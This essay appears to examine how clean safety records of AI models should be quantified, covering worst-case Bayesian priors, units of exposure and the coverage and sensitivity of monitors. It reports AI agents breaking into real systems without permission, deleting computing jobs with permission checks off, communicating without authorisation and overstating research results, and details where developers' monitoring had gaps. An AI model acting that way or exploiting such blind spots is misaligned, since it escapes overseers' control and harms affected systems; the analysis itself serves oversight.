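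### Reasoning from the worst prior

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors rarely have grounds for so much detail. When failures are plentiful, the data soon outweigh whatever prior the assessors chose. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that catastrophic failures are too rare for this to happen. When there are few or none, a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can determine the answer.

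In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the least favourable conclusion that any complete prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the assessor states only $P_0$, the probability that the system is fault-free. The method has to decide what failure rate a faulty system would have, and they prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining belief on a single rate $q$. After $t$ clean uses, the probability of surviving another $s$ is

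$$\frac{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{t+s}}{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{t}}.$$

The worst $q$, which gives the lowest survival probability, belongs to a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. If $q$ is near 0, the future looks safe because even a faulty system would almost never fail. It also looks safe if $q$ is near 1, because a faulty system would have failed at once, so the clean record shows that this one is fault-free. If $P_0$ is 50% and the period ahead is as long as the record, the worst fault would on average have caused about 0.9 failures already.

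The formula gives these guaranteed chances of no failure:

| Prior belief that the system is fault-free | As much use again | Ten times as much use | Unlimited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

Littlewood and Strigini's earlier assumption that all failure rates are equally likely gave a 50% chance of no failures over the same amount of use again, and a one in eleven chance over ten times as much. Starting from even odds that the system has no faults therefore gives a much higher chance, especially over long periods, even though this method assumes the worst about everything else.

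Strigini and Povyakalo show that choosing a prior that looks pessimistic, instead of searching for the worst case, can lead to overconfidence. An assessor with a $P_0$ of 50% might assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1, so that on average it fails half the time. A system that failed that often would do so almost immediately, so a short clean record makes the assessor nearly certain that there is no fault. After 1,000 clean uses, the chance of another 1,000 is 99.95% under this prior, but 83% in the worst case.

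Rushby and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how aviation authorities can sensibly approve a new aircraft. Flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million by the time they wrote. The tests can support a forecast for the first six months of a small fleet, but not for that many flights. If those months pass without a failure, they support a forecast for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. A developer could release a model in similar stages. But the chance of passing every stage may still be little higher than the original $P_0$, even if each stage looks safe when it begins.

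### Driverless cars again

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a case that Kalra and Paddock studied for RAND, in which self-driving cars had to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers. Before any road testing, an assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the cars have met their maker's safety target $\varepsilon$. In the example, this target is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, so the assessor does not have to believe the cars are perfect. The testing has to establish only that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human rate $p$.

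The least favourable prior again has two points. It places the belief $\theta$ exactly at the target, since that is the highest death rate which still meets it and so the one that a clean record favours least. It places the rest just above the human rate, where unsafe cars are hardest to detect. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are therefore at least

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)^n.$$

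A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at even odds reaches it after about 273 million miles, very close to RAND's figure. One who starts 90% confident needs 69 million miles, and one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million.

The assessor was already 90% confident before the cars were driven, and the 69 million miles only reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to 5%. They roughly halve the odds of the worse hypothesis, whereas RAND's mileage divides them by about twenty. Nothing in the stated beliefs supports a rate better than the target, so no number of clean miles can justify a claim that the cars are safer than that.

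### After the first failure

A single genuine failure refutes the belief that a system is perfect. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that one failure can do similar damage to an assessor's confidence even if the assessor never claimed the system was perfect. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure probability is below one in 10,000, and the system then fails once and succeeds a million times. The guaranteed probability that it will get through its next uses without a failure is zero, and more successes will not raise it.

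This happens because the stated belief divides the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges, below and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at a failure probability of exactly zero, which the single failure rules out. It can put the remaining 10% arbitrarily close to a failure probability of one. A system that failed that often would almost never succeed a million times, but it is the only hypothesis left.

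To avoid the collapse, the assessor must also be able to justify some belief that the system is very reliable but not perfect. That belief covers a third range of failure probabilities, with a lower end above zero and an upper end far below one. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which this middle range runs from one in a million to one in 10,000 and has a prior probability of only about one in 10,000. The target is a 99% chance of getting through 46 further uses. The conservative method can reach this target, but it needs many more uses than a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. With no failures, it requires 46,861 uses, compared with 4,602 for the other prior. With one failure, the totals are 52,320 and 9,229.

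After a model's first incident, its developer can no longer claim that such incidents never happen, however many clean conversations follow. The four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, for example, refuted any claim that these models never enter real systems without permission. The record could still support a claim that such events are rare, but only for an assessor who has separate reasons to think the fault was small.

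Critics may object that these results are too pessimistic, because nobody really believes that a system with a million successes and one failure is about to fail every time, or that every faulty system has exactly the failure rate that makes a forecast worst. Salako and Muhammad call the first objection misguided. The method can only be as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so a guarantee of zero means that the evidence is too weak to exclude a very bad system. An assessor who knows more can state more detailed beliefs, which bring the answer closer to that of ordinary Bayesian inference. Strigini and Povyakalo concede more to the critics. They call pessimism a "two-edged sword" that avoids dangerous errors but may make a prediction useless, and they recommend using a specific prior whenever there are strong reasons for it. Comparing the resulting prediction with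 the worst case then shows how much it depends on that prior.

This reply is convincing if the worst case serves as a guarantee. Someone choosing between two models will usually want a best estimate, though, and the worst case is a poor one. An assessor also can't assume that the same prior is the worst case for every calculation. In the vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues show that a prior that is worst for the probability of meeting a bound can be too optimistic about the average failure rate, and vice versa.

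Although the method is pessimistic in other respects, it takes the assessor's stated beliefs at face value. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An assessor of critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. Suppose the assessor of the driverless cars said 90% when the evidence justified only 50%. After 69 million clean miles, the calculation would give 95% confidence that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, when the guaranteed figure should have been 68%. The method also usually assumes independent trials, and small departures from independence can change its results considerably.

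## Choosing the unit in which use is counted

Every formula for a clean record contains $n$, the number of uses without a failure, but none specifies what counts as one use. A developer whose model has worked for a month without committing sabotage could truthfully set $n$ at ten billion tokens (the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes), three million conversations or forty customers. The ceiling on the failure rate would then be three in ten billion per token, one in a million per conversation or about 7% per customer.

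Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define a test run as a stretch of execution for which it makes sense to ask whether the software performed correctly. They recommend choosing a unit on which the failure rate is roughly constant. For many programs, the processor time a program uses is a better unit than calendar time, because a program can't fail while it isn't running. But if the length of a run is unrelated to whether it fails, they would count runs instead, since each run then has the same chance of failing however long it lasts.

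### Failure per demand and failure per hour

A nuclear reactor's shutdown system may wait for years and then have to act within seconds. Engineers measure its reliability as a probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. A flight computer works continuously, so they measure its reliability as a failure rate per hour.

The safety standard IEC 61508 sets separate requirements for demands and hours. In Ladkin's version of its figures, software that works on demand needs 30,000 demands without a failure to qualify for the strictest level at 95% confidence, while software that runs continuously needs 300 million hours without one. These requirements match only for a system that faces a demand about once every 10,000 hours, or fourteen months. If nothing has ever triggered a shutdown system, even 300 million hours without an incident are no evidence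 about whether it would work.

A chat assistant resembles the shutdown system. It does nothing until a message arrives, and unless it has a memory feature, each conversation starts from the same state. Ladkin explains that this kind of reset lets engineers treat a protection system's demands as separate trials, because nothing carries over from one demand to affect the next. Failure per conversation or per request is therefore a natural measure for a chat assistant.

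An autonomous agent is closer to the flight computer, since a longer run gives it more time to go wrong. But an hourly rate assumes that failure is about equally likely in every hour. Ladkin discusses a customer who has about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it for a critical function. He objects that the chance of failure depends on what state the system is in. It almost never fails within microseconds of starting up, or nobody could use it, but once it has entered a fatal sequence of steps, it may be certain to fail within microseconds. He thinks a whole run, from start-up to shutdown, is a more plausible trial.

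His objection applies to agents too. In its fifth hour, an agent is working from a long history of its own decisions and may have run into obstacles that did not exist in the first hour. If the agent has a definite task to finish, the task is a better unit than the hour, as long as the developer also reports how long the tasks took. An agent that watches a company's servers indefinitely has no task to finish, so hours or days are the practical choice.

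Sometimes one system needs both measures. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of reactor systems that control the plant continuously and also protect it in an emergency. Similarly, an agent might manage a warehouse's orders all day and occasionally have to refuse a fraudulent payment request. An hourly rate would suit its routine work, but only the fraudulent requests test whether it refuses them.

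### From tokens to deployments

Developers can count tokens exactly, because they charge customers for them. Tokens are a suitable unit for accidental slips in the random choice of words, because each token carries its own small risk. They are a poor unit for deliberate misbehaviour, because a model that plants a flaw in a program may write hundreds of tokens to carry out one decision, and the count also includes tokens from unrelated tasks, such as writing recipes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports some of its researchers' use in money. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Money would be an even worse unit for a safety record, since a price cut would make the same use look smaller.

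A single response, often called a turn, suits harms that one answer can do, such as giving instructions for making a poison. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives a model the same prompt many times and treats each response as an independent trial, which Broadwater calls a practical approximation. Some models that scored about the same when tested a few times per prompt had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. This is unsurprising, because a model that complies with a dangerous request one time in ten has a 73% chance of refusing it three times in a row. But counting turns overstates the exposure when a harm takes several turns. If a user's persistence gets a model to comply at the twentieth message, the first nineteen refusals are hardly separate successes.

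Conversations are a better unit for counting manipulation or the encouragement of a user's delusions, which may be visible only over a whole exchange. But counting conversations gives a one-line question the same weight as an exchange that lasts for weeks. It also requires a record of which messages belong together. Developers have this record for their own apps, but often lack it for customers who connect their own software to the model through an API (a programming interface). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

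Anthropic therefore studied API use at the level of individual tool calls, in which a model uses other software to run code or send a message, for example. The tool call is a natural unit for counting unauthorised actions like deleting a database. But many tool calls only read a file or make a small change, and an agent that edits one file forty times adds forty to the count. Anthropic warns that its random sample of tool calls overrepresents long workflows for this reason.

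The task is a suitable unit when the concern is that a model will sabotage a piece of work or cheat to make unfinished work look complete. Tasks are harder to count because someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Counting them also gives a two-minute repair the same weight as a two-day project. OpenAI reduces this second problem by sorting its researchers' tasks by how long each would take a person. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded.

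Agent-hours account for how long agents run, so they suit misbehaviour that builds up gradually. They can be measured with a clock, but they include the time an agent spends waiting for a long computation. The amount of work done in an hour also varies. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version, so a ceiling on incidents per hour calculated from the ordinary version could be much too low for the fast one. Agents can also launch helpers, called subagents, and five of these working in parallel for an hour could count as one agent-hour or five.

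The number of users matters more than the number of messages when the risk is emotional dependence or misuse by a determined criminal. Developers usually count accounts, so they include people who tried the product once and left, and they count someone with two accounts twice.

Some misbehaviour depends on how a customer has set the model up, for example by giving it access to clients' email and telling it to maximise sales. For such misbehaviour, the unit should be the distinct deployment, meaning one combination of instructions, tools and permissions. If a million clean conversations all took place in twelve deployments, the 95% ceiling on the share of such deployments that cause misbehaviour is still about 22%. Counting copies of one template as separate deployments would make this ceiling too low. The developer may not know enough to avoid this mistake, since Anthropic says it has limited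 visibility into the systems its customers build.

One product can therefore need several units. Strigini and Littlewood say that the operator of a telephone exchange might accept losing an occasional call but would demand a much lower chance of the whole exchange failing, which would also cut off emergency calls. Similarly, the developer of an assistant could report insulting answers per turn and incidents of data destruction per task.

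### One record in several units

Suppose a chat assistant has held a million conversations without an incident, averaging 2,000 tokens, ten turns and six minutes each. The ceiling on the incident rate is three per million conversations, or 1.5 per billion tokens. The two rates are equivalent, since 1.5 incidents per billion tokens, multiplied by 2,000 tokens per conversation, is three per million conversations.

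The figure per token looks 2,000 times better, and counting individual letters would improve it further. But dividing a trial into smaller pieces adds no information. If each of $n$ conversations has a small probability $p$ of an incident, and someone divides each into $k$ equal pieces, there are $nk$ pieces with a probability of about $p/k$ each. The probability of a clean record is then

$$\left(1-\frac{p}{k}\right)^{nk} \approx e^{-np},$$

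which does not depend on $k$. Strigini and Littlewood reach the same practical conclusion about testing a telephone exchange: dividing the test into long or short runs hardly changes the total operation needed to show a given reliability. For a billion more conversations of the same kind, the ceiling is 3,000 incidents in either unit.

The choice of unit starts to matter when the future use is of a different kind. Suppose the developer now gives the same model tools and sells it as an agent. Each run lasts eight hours, uses two million tokens and makes 500 tool calls. Anthropic measures a turn from when Claude starts working until it stops, so by that definition the whole run could be a single turn. Carrying the chat record's ceiling over to the agent gives these results:

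| Unit | Amount in the chat record | Amount in one agent run | Ceiling per million agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | 1 | 0.3 incidents |
| Conversation or run | 1 million | 1 | 3 incidents |
| Hour | 100,000 | 8 | 240 incidents |
| Token | 2 billion | 2 million | 3,000 incidents |
| Tool call | 0 | 500 | No ceiling |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the highest numerical ceiling is 10,000 times the lowest because the rows differ in what they assume about longer runs. Counting tokens assumes that risk grows with the amount of text, while counting conversations assumes that eight hours of unsupervised work is no riskier than six minutes of chat. The chat record can't be used to tell which assumption is right, because it contains no long runs. If the misbehaviour requires a tool, the chat record also includes no opportunities for it.

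A record with no incidents cannot show which unit is right, even if its runs vary in length, because there are no failures to compare. The developer could check whether a milder and more common fault, such as ignoring an instruction, becomes more frequent with more tokens, hours or runs. This would be some guide to the right unit, though serious misbehaviour might follow a different pattern.

### Counting opportunities

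For deliberate misbehaviour, the best unit is the opportunity, an occasion on which the misbehaviour was possible and had a trigger or a purpose. An opportunity corresponds to a demand on the reactor's shutdown system. If ten million people start asking an assistant for recipes, the ceiling per conversation falls, but the ceiling per opportunity stays the same because those conversations add no opportunities for sabotage.

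Suppose a model has completed a million programming tasks without sabotage. In 50,000 of them, it could change shared code without human review. In 400 of those, sabotage would also have served some identifiable purpose, such as hiding an earlier mistake. The ceiling on the sabotage rate is three in a million for all tasks, about one in 17,000 for unreviewed tasks, and about one in 130 for unreviewed tasks with a purpose for sabotage. The three figures come from the same evidence but are useful to different people. A customer who has one task of the last kind each day has to allow for nearly three acts of sabotage a year.

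Opportunities are hard to count because someone has to decide from logs what qualifies as one. A reactor's sensors record when the temperature crosses a limit, but no instrument does this for a language model. The easier part is deciding whether the misbehaviour was possible, which depends on the model's tools and permissions. Even this requires more than a list of the model's actions, because an agent that could have deleted a database but didn't had an opportunity that the list won't show. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, but this figure covers only actions that agents took. They may have had many more chances to take irreversible ones.

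Deciding whether misbehaviour would have served a purpose is harder, because it depends on what goals the model might have, and those are often in dispute. Access to a spare server would be an opportunity for a model trying to copy itself, but would matter little for one that only exaggerates its success to please users. Reviewers who have one goal in mind may miss the opportunities that matter for another.

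Counting mistakes can make the ceiling too high or too low. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, including by whether a person was involved. In a set of classifications that Anthropic checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This would make a count of unsupervised actions too low and the ceiling too high, which is a cautious error. But an agent that seems to be working alone may have a human reviewer later in the process whom Anthropic cannot see, and counting its actions as unsupervised would make the ceiling too low. Anthropic also could not tell whether agents' financial trades were real, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

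These problems are a reason to publish the counting rule rather than go back to counting tokens. The developer can write the rule before anyone searches for incidents, and ask two people to apply it separately to the same sample of logs to see how often they disagree. It can also publish a broad count of every occasion when the misbehaviour was possible, beside a narrower count of those when there was also a purpose for it. The broad count is enough for accidents, because a model can issue a destructive command by mistake, without any purpose.

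### What the published figures cover

Anthropic's study has detailed figures on how long agents work alone, but only for late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn and more than 45 minutes by early January, after which this threshold fell somewhat. At the January figure, a million turns would include only about 1,000 longer than 45 minutes. If all million were free of incidents, the ceiling on the incident rate would be three in a million for turns in general but about three in 1,000 for the longest ones.

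Supervision also varied with the user's experience and the task's complexity. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. A record of mostly simple tasks therefore contains a smaller share of unsupervised work than a record of complex ones.

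In a later analysis, Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person over about half a year, yet the company says users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so the sample must contain only a small part of their use. It may be adequate for studying how people work, but neither its session count nor its number of people would measure Claude Code's total exposure.

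In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on its internal use. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. If that was the average all month, they worked for about 22 million agent-hours. But the number of separate runs is unknown, because it depends on how long each run lasted. If each lasted an hour, there were about 22 million runs, and the ceiling for a misbehaviour that never occurred would be about one in 7.4 million per run. If each lasted a day, there were about 930,000 runs, and the ceiling would be about one in 310,000.

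The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and a monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, or about one for every thousand agent-hours, although the per-decision rate makes them sound extremely rare. A blocked decision was not necessarily misbehaviour, and a decision could be anything from opening a file to starting a large experiment.

A separate monitor checks the agents' work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the monitor's flagging rate as one or two cases per 1,000, but does not make clear whether that means 1,000 decisions or 1,000 transcripts. If it means transcripts,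 Mint's figure implies between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. If it means decisions, the number of transcripts could be far smaller.

OpenAI measured its research staff's use of agents against human working time. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Converting this ratio into total agent-hours requires the number of human workdays, and OpenAI says its measurements miss some usage. It also reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Because that estimate is of human working time, it is not evidence that an agent worked for that long or without help.

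These figures show that agents are doing an enormous amount of work, but none of the figures is a count of opportunities. An agent in a sealed test environment might add as much to the 30,000 as an agent that could change the company's security settings.

### Reporting the count

A developer that cites a clean record should state the unit, the number of units, the rule for including them and the period they cover. For example, it might report that between 1 March and 31 August its model completed 52,000 programming tasks in which it could change shared code without human review, counting both internal and customer use but excluding tests. The developer should also state how long the tasks took, so that readers do not apply a record of ten-minute tasks to an agent that will run overnight.

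The inclusion rule has to be the same for uses and incidents. Anthropic's four unauthorised break-ins happened during security tests, so a record that leaves them out for that reason must also leave the other tests out of its count of uses. If a developer changes its unit between reports, it should recalculate the earlier figures in the new unit. Otherwise a switch from tasks to tokens could look like a sudden improvement in safety.

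## Whether a failure would have been noticed

The zero-failure bound of $3/n$ assumes that every failure in the record is known. People and monitors examine only some of a popular model's conversations, and can miss failures even in those, so the true upper bound on the failure rate is higher than $3/n$.

### Correcting the bound

Coverage, $c$, is the share of uses that any person or automated monitor examined. Sensitivity, $s$, is the probability that they recognised an incident if a use they examined contained one. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ per use, each use has a probability $pcs$ of producing a recorded incident. The probability of recording nothing in $n$ uses is therefore $(1-pcs)^n$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

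$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,c\,s}.$$

So the record is equivalent to only $ncs$ fully observed uses. Suppose a model has held a billion conversations, its developer examined 1% of them, and the examiners would recognise half of the incidents they saw. The record is then equivalent to five million fully observed conversations, and the ceiling on the incident rate is 200 times higher, at 6 per 10 million conversations instead of 3 per billion.

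That ceiling allows for about 600 incidents in the billion conversations so far. Each incident had a 99.5% chance of going unrecorded, so if there were fewer than about 600, the chance that none was recorded is above 5%.

Imperfect detection weakens the Bayesian argument just as much. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that the model commits sabotage once in a million uses could nearly rule this out after ten million clean uses, if someone had checked every one. With the coverage and sensitivity in this example, the same record would lower the probability only to about 9.6%.

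The formula assumes that the examined conversations are as likely as the others to contain an incident. A developer may catch far more incidents than the formula implies if it examines the riskiest 1% of conversations, or far fewer if it leaves out its riskiest settings.

Drug regulators have the same problem, because they rely partly on doctors to report side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the reports with a fuller count. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. If doctors report only 6% of cases and a drug has produced no reports of some side effect, the ceiling on that side effect's rate is about $50/n$ instead of $3/n$. Under-reporting of serious reactions was lower in general practice, at about 80%, but still around 95% in hospital studies. Doctors also know they are supposed to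 report side effects, whereas most chatbot users have never been told to report misbehaviour.

### Where reports come from

User complaints are a good way to learn about rudeness, strange behaviour and deleted files. Anthropic says its staff often hear of significantly strange behaviour through thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media. But users have to notice that something is wrong, blame the model and bother to complain. They may believe a subtly wrong research result, and those who wanted help with a crime will not complain about getting it.

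Automated graders, which are usually language models, can read far more than people can and can catch failures that upset no one. Anthropic's monitoring found several instances of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that nobody had otherwise detected. Graders are good at catching misbehaviour that is visible in the text, such as an insult or a stated plan to deceive, but bad at catching it when the text looks normal and the fault is in something they cannot check, such as an experiment that the model set up slightly wrongly.

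A developer's staff depend on the model's work, so they have a reason to check it. Anthropic says that its employees know the mistakes Mythos Preview commonly makes, such as overstating research results, and do not take its claims at face value. But an employee who is used to honest mistakes may assume that a deliberate one is honest too.

Noticing something odd is also not enough if nobody acts on it. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cited OpenAI's account of its own agents' misconduct. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI disclosed the wider failure about eight weeks later.

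Security logs record connections, logins and file changes regardless of what the model reports. This makes them well suited to detecting break-ins, though they are nearly useless for spotting a biased summary of the evidence. Someone also has to keep and read them. Casar asked Anthropic whether it had collected network logs from the tests in which its models broke into real systems and who was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that the company's reply did not address this.

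Outside researchers can test a model in ways that its developer did not think of. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in late July 2026, using several models with open internet access and the usual safeguards removed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report*, says that models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Outside researchers can find misbehaviour in their own tests, but they cannot see customers' private conversations or a developer's internal use.

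Some failures are noticed only because of the damage they cause. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. An agent working for this employee started helpers with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. If the helper had copied the jobs' results instead of deleting the jobs, Anthropic might not have noticed.

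### How much a developer examines

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its internal use of Claude it monitors. The blogger thezvi quotes them from the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor checks the model's responses, including its written reasoning, and covers every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups. Another checks both the request and the response. It covers 25% of exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an action with real effects, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently.

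The table shows what these rates would mean for the second monitor alone. It assumes a million exchanges of each type, no recorded incidents and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Share examined | Equivalent fully observed exchanges | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 25% | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.2% | 1,600 | 1 in 530 |
| 0.02% | 160 | 1 in 53 |

These ceilings apply to misbehaviour that takes a single exchange, such as one destructive command. A longer scheme gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If misbehaviour is recognisable in each of ten exchanges, and the developer samples each independently at 25%, the chance of examining at least one is 94%. At a 0.2% sampling rate the chance is 2%, and it reaches 86% only after about a thousand exchanges. A developer therefore has to state coverage in the same unit as its count of uses, because examining a quarter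 of all exchanges might mean examining part of nearly every long task but only a quarter of the short ones.

An average over the whole company can also mislead. If 90% of internal exchanges had 25% coverage and 10% had none, the average would be 22.5%, but the record would contain no evidence about the unmonitored 10%. According to the passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding use, although it logs most of it. It also skips steps without a tool call, apparently, thezvi thinks, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. He objects that nobody should create a zone completely safe from monitoring, and that a model can, for example, persuade a user without a tool. This is a good objection, because even a very low random sampling rate across all use would put some ceiling on the rate of failures, which is not possible for a type of use that is excluded.

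The largest gap was in testing. In April, Anthropic wrote that its automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations, although it kept transcripts of most of them for later investigation. After the break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. This should make future records more informative, but it does not increase coverage of the earlier months.

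### Testing the monitors

Developers cannot estimate their monitoring's sensitivity from a clean record, because the record contains no known incidents to test the monitoring on. They therefore stage misbehaviour, mix the transcripts with real traffic and count how many the monitoring catches.

Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview describes a small test of the company's monitoring, which has two stages. The first flags suspicious transcripts, and the second filters out false alarms and passes the most worrying cases to people. The company added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them.

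The estimate of that stage's sensitivity is 80%, but five examples are very few. A filter that caught only 34% of such transcripts would still catch at least four out of five about 5% of the time, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the sensitivity is at least 34%. Catching all five would have raised that lower bound to 55%. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, a developer would have to plant 29 examples and the filter would have to catch them all. This follows from applying the rule of three to the filter's misses.

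This uncertainty also raises the ceiling on the model's failure rate. If the sensitivity is exactly 80%, the ceiling is $3.75/(nc)$. To be 95% confident overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the sensitivity and 2.5% in the failure count. The sensitivity could then be as low as 28%, which raises the ceiling to about $13/(nc)$. Planting more examples would lower the ceiling with much less work than collecting more than three times as many conversations.

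Anthropic tested the first stage more thoroughly. These are some of its results for the version of the monitor in use in April:

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff staged in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| A hard benchmark of 20 cases, each run three times | 87% |
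| The same benchmark after a long stretch of harmless text | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor caught all the artificial and staged misbehaviour in the first two rows but missed two of the seven real cases. Seven cases are too few to prove that real misbehaviour is harder to catch, but there are good reasons to expect it to be. People who write planted examples usually know what the monitor looks for, and they tend to make the misbehaviour clear so that everyone agrees it counts. Real misbehaviour may be ambiguous or occupy a few lines of a very long task, and the benchmark results suggest that length alone affects detection.

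Even the real cases may be easier to detect than average, because the test could include only incidents that someone had noticed. The best real cases for testing the monitor are those that people found without its help. Anthropic says this was often true of the kind of incident it tested here.

However, planted examples are not always easier to catch. In testing, Anthropic's other monitor, which reads only the model's responses, caught at least 96% of cases from a standard set of staged sabotage tasks but only 72% of artificially written reasoning. In some of the missed cases, the model considered a bad action and then rejected it. A developer might reasonably exclude those cases when estimating how often the monitor would catch bad actions that the model took.

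An estimate of sensitivity also has to cover every step until someone records the incident. If the first stage catches 71% of incidents, as it did with the seven real cases, and the second passes on 80% of those, together they catch about 57%. This assumes that the second stage's 80% rate holds for the incidents the first stage catches, which may not be true. Anthropic reports that the first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not surface either. According to thezvi, the August version of the second stage removed most of the genuine cases in two tests, while cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185.

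Some filtering is unavoidable because even a 1% flagging rate produces far more transcripts than the 50 or so a week that Anthropic's researchers read. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that they had dismissed some of the automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Those warnings concerned training tasks rather than the model's behaviour in use, but a reviewer tired of false alarms could dismiss a real incident in the same way.

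### Failures found months later

The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 happened in April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Whether they would have is hard to prove either way, but the timing makes his complaint plausible. A fourth break-in came to light in August after going unnoticed for about seven months.

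These cases provide a rare check on the arithmetic. Before the first search, someone who knew of no break-ins and treated the roughly 141,000 transcripts it covered as a clean record would have put the break-in rate at no more than about one in 47,000. But Anthropic later explained that one of the three incidents consisted of four separate runs, which brings the total to six. The actual rate was therefore at least one in about 23,500, twice the supposed maximum.

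After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the earlier absence of complaints, because someone had looked for incidents. Finding all four known cases is also a small test of the search's sensitivity. It shows with 95% confidence that the search catches at least 47% of such cases. If the rate is exactly 47%, there could have been up to four more incidents and the search would still have had more than a 5% chance of missing all of them. Incidents unlike the known four could be harder to find, in which case the search would have missed more of them.

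A clean record can also result from a recording system that is switched off. The August *Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic's safeguards for blocking help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The fault also stopped the system from logging conversations that the safeguards would have flagged, so there would have been no flags even if thousands of people had misused the models.

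Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could investigate afterwards. A Claude model read every human message from the period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful use.

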